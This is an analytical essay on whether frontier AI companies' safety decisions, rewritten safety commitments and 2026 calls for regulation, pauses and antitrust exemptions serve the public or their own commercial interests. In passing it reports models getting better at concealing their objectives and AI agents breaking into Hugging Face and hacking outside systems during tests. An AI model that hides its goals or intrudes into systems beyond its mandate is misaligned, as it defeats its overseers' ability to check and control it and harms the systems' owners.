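The rivals are an imperfect comparison because a reputation for caution is probably worth more to Anthropic than to them. Even so, the refusal had a visible cost, and Anthropic has maintained it for nine months. This record supports a motive beyond profit but does not prove one. It is also hard to reconcile with Lévesque's claim about "any tensions".

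Anthropic's structure may have contributed to its refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that Anthropic's governance makes it harder to present a controversial contract as good for its mission, whereas a company with a charitable parent can say that the income supports the charity. But Anthropic's founders chose the structure, so their convictions could explain both the structure and the refusal.

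The case is little evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a model, because Anthropic gave up a customer but could continue its research at the same speed. People can also disagree about whether the refusal served the public. One view is that it did, because it shielded people from surveillance and unreliable weapons. Another is that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army uses a legal product, although that claim is weaker if the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

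Amodei's statement also said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic may have done this in the public interest, to keep a powerful technology from a hostile state. But the cutoff also made it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude, and it suited an American company that wanted government contracts. The available evidence does not show how much each motive mattered.

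### Models kept from the public

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, but gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, with up to $100 million of free use. It wanted them to fix the flaws Mythos could find before attackers had a similar model. A company that cared only about revenue might have sold the model to everyone.

But when computing power is scarce, withholding a model costs less than it appears to. If Mythos could have earned $500 million a month, and the same chips could earn $450 million running older models, withholding it would cost $50 million a month. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities, and a limited release makes it harder for rivals to copy. A company short of chips might have made the same choice for these commercial reasons.

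Anthropic later widened access to Mythos. TechSpot reports that the company reached an agreement with the administration in June that allowed it to release Mythos and another model, Fable, after a shutdown tied to security concerns. By then the government evidently had some say in the timing. A temporary delay can still be a real sacrifice if it lasts until the work it was meant for is finished. But the Mythos decision fits both a safety explanation and a commercial one without evidence of whether the release date depended on software makers repairing the flaws or on chips becoming available and rivals catching up.

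An older and more persuasive case is Anthropic's decision not to release a first version of Claude that it had trained by the summer of 2022. It kept the model for safety research, partly because it did not want to speed up an AI race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. Anthropic probably lost a large part of the consumer market because of the delay, and OpenAI has led that market ever since.

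In 2022, Anthropic had no large reputation to protect and could gain little publicity by holding back a product that few people knew existed. A sacrifice made under those conditions is the strongest evidence of a company's motives. However, hardly anyone foresaw how popular chatbots would be, and even OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview. A small company with little computing power might have waited for ordinary business reasons, without realising what it was giving up. The public-spirited explanation is somewhat stronger here than for Mythos, but Anthropic knowingly gave up less than it ended up losing.

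In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months, saying it was worried about misuse such as automated fake news. This is much weaker evidence that companies give up revenue for safety. OpenAI was not selling the model, so waiting cost it almost no revenue and brought it a good deal of attention.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all loosened a written commitment since the start of 2025.

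| Company and date | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of forbidden uses; "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Countries are competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead |
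| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | The rival's release would already have increased the danger, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less of it |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Separate lists of what Anthropic will do alone and what the whole industry should do; a delay if Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | If careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace |

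In 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles it had pledged to follow and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. Google also had a commercial reason to adopt its old pledge, since thousands of employees had protested against a military project and it risked losing staff.

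Five months after Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each for Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Google's contract is worth less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's annual revenue, though it could lead to larger defence work. The public-spirited explanation, which someone can sincerely believe, is that democracies need the best technology to defend themselves. The contract alone is too small to prove a commercial motive.

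The breadth of the change is better evidence, because Google removed its whole list of prohibited uses. If it had wanted only to help democracies defend themselves, it could have allowed defence work and kept a ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Anthropic did. Removing the whole list makes the commercial explanation more likely, because a company has the most freedom to accept future contracts if it rules nothing out in advance. But Google may also have thought that fixed lists become outdated, so its motive remains uncertain.

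OpenAI has promised that before it uses its clause about rivals, it will confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It has also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The public-interest case for the clause is reasonable when the danger is the same whichever model it comes from. If a free model already explains how to carry out an attack, blocking the same explanation in ChatGPT protects few people. The commercial explanation is that OpenAI did not want to lose customers to a less restricted rival, and either motive would give it a reason to want the clause.

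OpenAI's conditions might not prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, one developer releases a model at 4, and OpenAI drops from 8 to 5. OpenAI has kept its promise to stay above its rival, but if every other developer had the same clause, the most careless one could lead all the others to lower their safeguards almost to its level. This is close to the race model's result. The first use of the clause will be more informative than its wording. A public announcement with evidence would support OpenAI's explanation, while an unannounced change would be strong evidence against it.

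Anthropic's revision matters most because its old policy came closest to a promise to stop. Since 2023, the company had said it would not train or release a dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under the new version, it publishes a plan for reducing its models' risks and regular reports on those risks. The reports may make its decisions easier to check, but they do not replace the promise to stop.

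By 2026, pausing under the old promise would have put billions of dollars of revenue at risk and made it harder to raise money. The promise was also becoming harder to keep. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result". Under the old policy, a company that could not tell whether a model was safe might have had to pause.

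Anthropic says that pausing alone would not make anyone safer. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, so if he means it, he would have reason to accept almost any financial loss for a pause that worked. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is sound if rivals would continue at the same speed and with weaker safeguards. It is weaker if a pause would persuade governments to act or lead other companies to slow down, which Anthropic cannot find out without pausing.

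Concern for the public and concern for revenue are both reasons to continue while rivals continue, so the revision does not show which one drove Anthropic's decision. The two would conflict if Anthropic had a clear lead and believed that its next model was dangerous. The new policy says it would then delay, but the company would have to judge for itself whether it was ahead and how great the danger was. Under financial pressure, it could justify continuing by citing a benchmark on which a rival was close behind.

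The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Within three days, Anthropic had loosened a promise that might have made it fall behind other frontier developers, and had refused to loosen limits that might have cost it billions of dollars. A company that cared only about money would probably have loosened both. Anthropic seems willing to lose customers over a principle, but not to let other developers get ahead.

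## Whether the companies' calls for regulation serve the public or themselves

If no frontier company will slow down alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that slows all of them. In 2026 the heads of several companies asked for something like this, and critics accused them of trying to hold back their competitors. Both sides may be partly right, because the same rule can protect the public and the company that proposed it.

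### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, since a government can keep new competitors out, which a company usually can't do. If a rule costs 100 million households $1 each and earns five companies $20 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists and most of the households will never hear of the rule. This idea became the basis of capture theory.

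Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, they sell less or charge more, and the company can raise its own price. It gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit does. In a well-known American case, a small coal company accused large mines of agreeing with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers, so high wages raised their costs less.

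Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that rules benefiting particular businesses last longest when somebody also supports them on moral grounds. Baptists in the American South campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought the sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In frontier AI, one person can have both moral and financial motives. Dario Amodei seems to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he also owns about $20 billion of shares in Anthropic, which strict rules might protect.

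A rule may still be good when some of its supporters stand to profit from it, but these theories are a reason to look closely at who would pay for it.

### How a revenue threshold changes who pays

Suppose a law makes every developer test its models, write reports and pay for an audit, at a fixed cost of $20 million a year. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.07% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. If the smaller company left the market, and the larger one could then raise its prices by 0.1% without losing customers, the larger one would take in another $30 million a year, leaving it $10 million better off after the cost of compliance.

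California and New York wrote their laws to avoid most of this problem. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York amended its RAISE Act to use the same revenue threshold from January 2027.

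| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% | Little or nothing |

The law's threshold gives the smallest companies a slight advantage over the largest, but the burden is heaviest for a company that has just crossed it. The laws are also mild for the leading companies. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in every 18 minutes.

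A threshold based only on computing power can become outdated. In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and still advises him, objected to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with over 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. Sacks thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He may well be right about the threshold, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used a little over half that much computation in January and the compute behind frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. But a revenue threshold like California's would address his objection and keep the rule.

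### What the companies asked for in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a coordinated pause. Amodei followed with an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Over the next four months, industry leaders and staff backed competing proposals.

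| Date | Proposal | Who backed it | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Frontier AI Standards Body | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A body that tests models before release, with industry funding and federal oversight | Nobody at first; reviews could later become compulsory |
| 24 July | "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" | 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI | Government support for open-weight models | Nobody |
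| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,300 employees of frontier companies | US support for tools that could slow automated AI research | Nobody yet |
| 12 September | Amodei's plan for a slower pace | Amodei, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis | Outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination between companies and between countries | Anthropic, for the evaluators only |
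| By early October | Antitrust exemption | AI companies | Permission to agree on slower development | Nobody |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | The six signatories, with no stated penalty |

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the July proposals as a clash over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Hassabis's standards body resembles FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the securities regulator oversees.

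The companies behind the open-weights letter argued that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of them also stood to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. The companies also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it said that it had never sought a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which it linked to the danger of authoritarian governments getting ahead. Such a crackdown would also make Anthropic's own model, Claude, harder to copy.

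*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, said that companies were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools", but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause.

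Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make models safe and outsiders time to check them, rather than stopping training. His plan would start with embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same sort of access as employees. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself, and govern the overall pace of development.

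Companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. Administration officials called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The White House Accord is one page long. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) found no consequences in it for a company that ignores it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and that Amodei called it only "a start". On 3 December the signatories and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (The Jerusalem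 Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### Several different accusations

Critics accuse the companies of different kinds of self-interest. Sacks mostly accuses the leading companies of wanting to hurt competitors. He said in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open-weight models, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He argued that treating Chinese models as stolen property would hurt American start-ups that build on them, such as Cursor. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries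 thrive under safety regulation.

In September Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. This is a serious alternative, because liability costs a company more when it does more harm, whereas a fixed compliance cost is hardest on the smallest companies. But a company can't pay the full damages for a disaster if they exceed what the company is worth.

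In an interview summarised by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Sacks called the frontier market a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2025, as AI czar, he had cited competition among five major American companies at the frontier as a sign that AI was avoiding centralised control. Sacks also has his own financial interest, since his firm invests in start-ups that benefit from cheap models and light rules.

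Yann LeCun thinks the companies' calls for regulation target open-weight models. When a senator reacted with alarm to Anthropic's 2025 report of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants strong regulation, suspects that the companies do not really want it. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) he criticised OpenAI for calling for rules in public while lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act. The response to SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, offers some support for his suspicion. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts how Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it hedged support. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which required much less of the company.

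The writer Cory Doctorow argued in a 2023 essay, *The Real AI Fight*, that warnings about superintelligence advertise the product and distract from the harm it already does. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, also calls the executives' warnings misdirection, and objects that the executives talk like bystanders to a danger that somebody else should prevent. The danger has been harder to dismiss as advertising since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face detected the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Barrett's complaint about bystanders still applies, since OpenAI was running the tests.

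Antitrust critics Hanley and Rao (2026) make a narrower argument in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

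The accusation that a company wants strict rules to crush its rivals conflicts with the one that it only pretends to want strict rules. But a company could want rules that hurt its rivals and resist rules that hurt itself, so the terms of each proposal are better evidence of the company's motives than its general attitude toward regulation.

### What the companies and their staff can say in reply

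Defenders point out that more than a thousand people signed "Pacing the Frontier" as individuals. Many were ordinary researchers, and their published comments, made "in a personal capacity", sound more frightened than calculating. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that the signatories were independent of the companies. Chief executives and founders signed too, most of the signatories probably own shares in their employers, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

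A second reply is that a slowdown would hurt the companies proposing it, because they have the most to lose. This is true if the developers behind them keep going. Suppose an open-weight developer is three months behind the leaders and continues at full speed while they work at half speed for six months. The leaders make three months' progress and the follower makes six, so the follower catches up.

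A leading AI company that wanted to slow down without losing its position would want its competitors to slow down too, or to have fewer chips and less access to its models' outputs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace and for tighter controls on chips and distillation. He has security reasons, since he fears that China would otherwise take the lead, but together these measures would also protect Anthropic commercially.

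The third reply is that a company in a race can't stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem in the same terms as the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test for another month. In that example, Sacks's advice to slow down and ask for nothing would penalise whichever company followed it.

That reply is more convincing for long delays than for short ones. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, yet OpenAI remained one of the leaders. The race also does not explain why Anthropic went ahead with its share sale after warning that the industry had to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Altman, by contrast, delayed OpenAI's listing,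 saying he wanted to be able to make confident decisions about safety. However, Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay may not have cost it much.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's warnings were not simply good for business. Its April announcement about Mythos led the administration to start acting as a gatekeeper for new models, and export controls later forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks. Anthropic may not have expected these consequences, but if it had issued the warnings purely as marketing, it would have reason to regret them.

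### What antitrust law already permits

American law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their benefits. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause in AI development looks much like such an agreement.

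The lawyer Nicholas Felstead, who had examined the problem in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), compares three kinds of pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026):

| How the pause works | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who tests models and orders pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still stop another company's work |
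| The companies promise one another to pause | High, because the promise limits what they sell |

Companies can make a pause credible by promising to stop, notifying one another, checking compliance and punishing cheating, but these steps also create good evidence of an agreement that may break antitrust law. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

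The law allows much other cooperation. Companies can share safety research and test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A federal statute on joint research, which the Mercatus Center discusses, keeps courts from automatically condemning genuine research ventures. Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a plan before they carry it out. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that the agencies could also issue guidance that good-faith safety research will be judged under the rule of reason.

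Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred something like this to an exemption. One warned of a long history of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby, which makes its experts' reluctance to exempt business somewhat more credible.

Competitors can legally lobby together for a law, even one that would harm their rivals, as the Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a case about coal miners' wages. If Congress then required a pause in AI development, companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. Companies that want an industry-wide slowdown therefore don't need an antitrust exemption to pursue one through legislation.

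The main difference between a law and a broad antitrust exemption is who decides when to slow down and for how long. A law would leave that to Congress, while a broad exemption would leave it to the companies, which might choose terms that suit them. In the example of two companies and a month of testing, each earned $2 billion more when both waited than when both rushed. That gain gives companies a reason to delay together for safety, but it is also why joint delays are suspect under antitrust law. The best argument for an exemption is speed, because Congress may take years to pass a law and the companies think the danger could arrive much sooner. A narrow, temporary exemption under government supervision would meet that need better than a broad one.

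### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, including children's online safety, so its total is weak evidence of what it wants from AI policy.

Election spending is more revealing because the industry funded opposing sides in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws and wants a light national standard, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Meta reportedly planned to spend $65 million to help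 candidates friendly to the industry, mostly in state races.

Brockman's donations support Marcus's suspicion. OpenAI's chief executive was calling for a slower pace, but Brockman, its president, had helped fund a campaign against many of the politicians likely to require one. Anthropic's donation matched its public position more closely, but it also fits the capture theory, since Anthropic might gain from the rules those candidates would write.

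In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates friendly to the industry may therefore have lost for other reasons in a year when Democrats won widely.

### Four tests for each proposal

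Since a company's motives are hard to observe, it is more useful to check whether its proposal binds the company itself, spares small rivals, gives enforcement to outsiders and costs the company money. A proposal that does all four could still be bad policy, but it is unlikely to be an attempt to gain a monopoly.

| Proposal | Binds its author? | Spares small rivals? | Outsiders enforce it? | Costs its author money? |
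|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Only if reviews become compulsory | Depends on which models it tests | Partly; industry pays, government oversees | Some fees, and delays if a model fails |
| Open-weights letter | No | Yes | Nothing to enforce | No; many signatories would gain |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not yet | Does not say | Probably governments | Not yet |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Yes, already | Yes, while voluntary | Partly; Anthropic chooses them | A little |
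| Amodei's proposed legislation | Yes, if Congress passes it | Depends on the threshold | Yes, if the government has real powers | Possibly a lot |
| Antitrust exemption | No | No; the leaders could set the terms | No, unless officials supervise | Perhaps not; profits could rise |
| White House Accord | Only morally | Yes; it covers six large companies | Partly; companies hire the auditors | A little |

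The exemption does worst on the tests because it would free the companies from a legal restraint without requiring anything of them. Hanley and Rao's suspicion is therefore reasonable, even if some of the executives sincerely want to slow down. The open-weights letter also fails most of the tests, but spreading access does help small companies.

The proposal for embedded evaluators passes one test but does poorly on another. Anthropic has committed to using them and has begun working with some. But Karpf asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 would be tempted to apply for a job at the company, and one whom the company paid well would have a reason not to upset it. Amodei notes that bank supervisors also work inside the firms they watch. Karpf replies that they are effective because the government requires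 them and can impose heavy fines.

The Accord's auditors could face the same problem. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor might have reported those warnings, but the Accord does not specify what would have happened next. The government could fix much of this by appointing the auditors itself, charging the companies for the audits and giving a regulator the power to act on the findings.

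Amodei's proposed limit on self-improving AI would probably hurt Anthropic the most, because it would restrict work Anthropic told investors it needed to keep up with its rivals. If the limit covered only American companies, Anthropic could lose ground to Chinese ones. If it covered everyone, Anthropic would give up some growth but might keep its lead. Whether smaller developers could still catch up would depend on where Congress set the limit.
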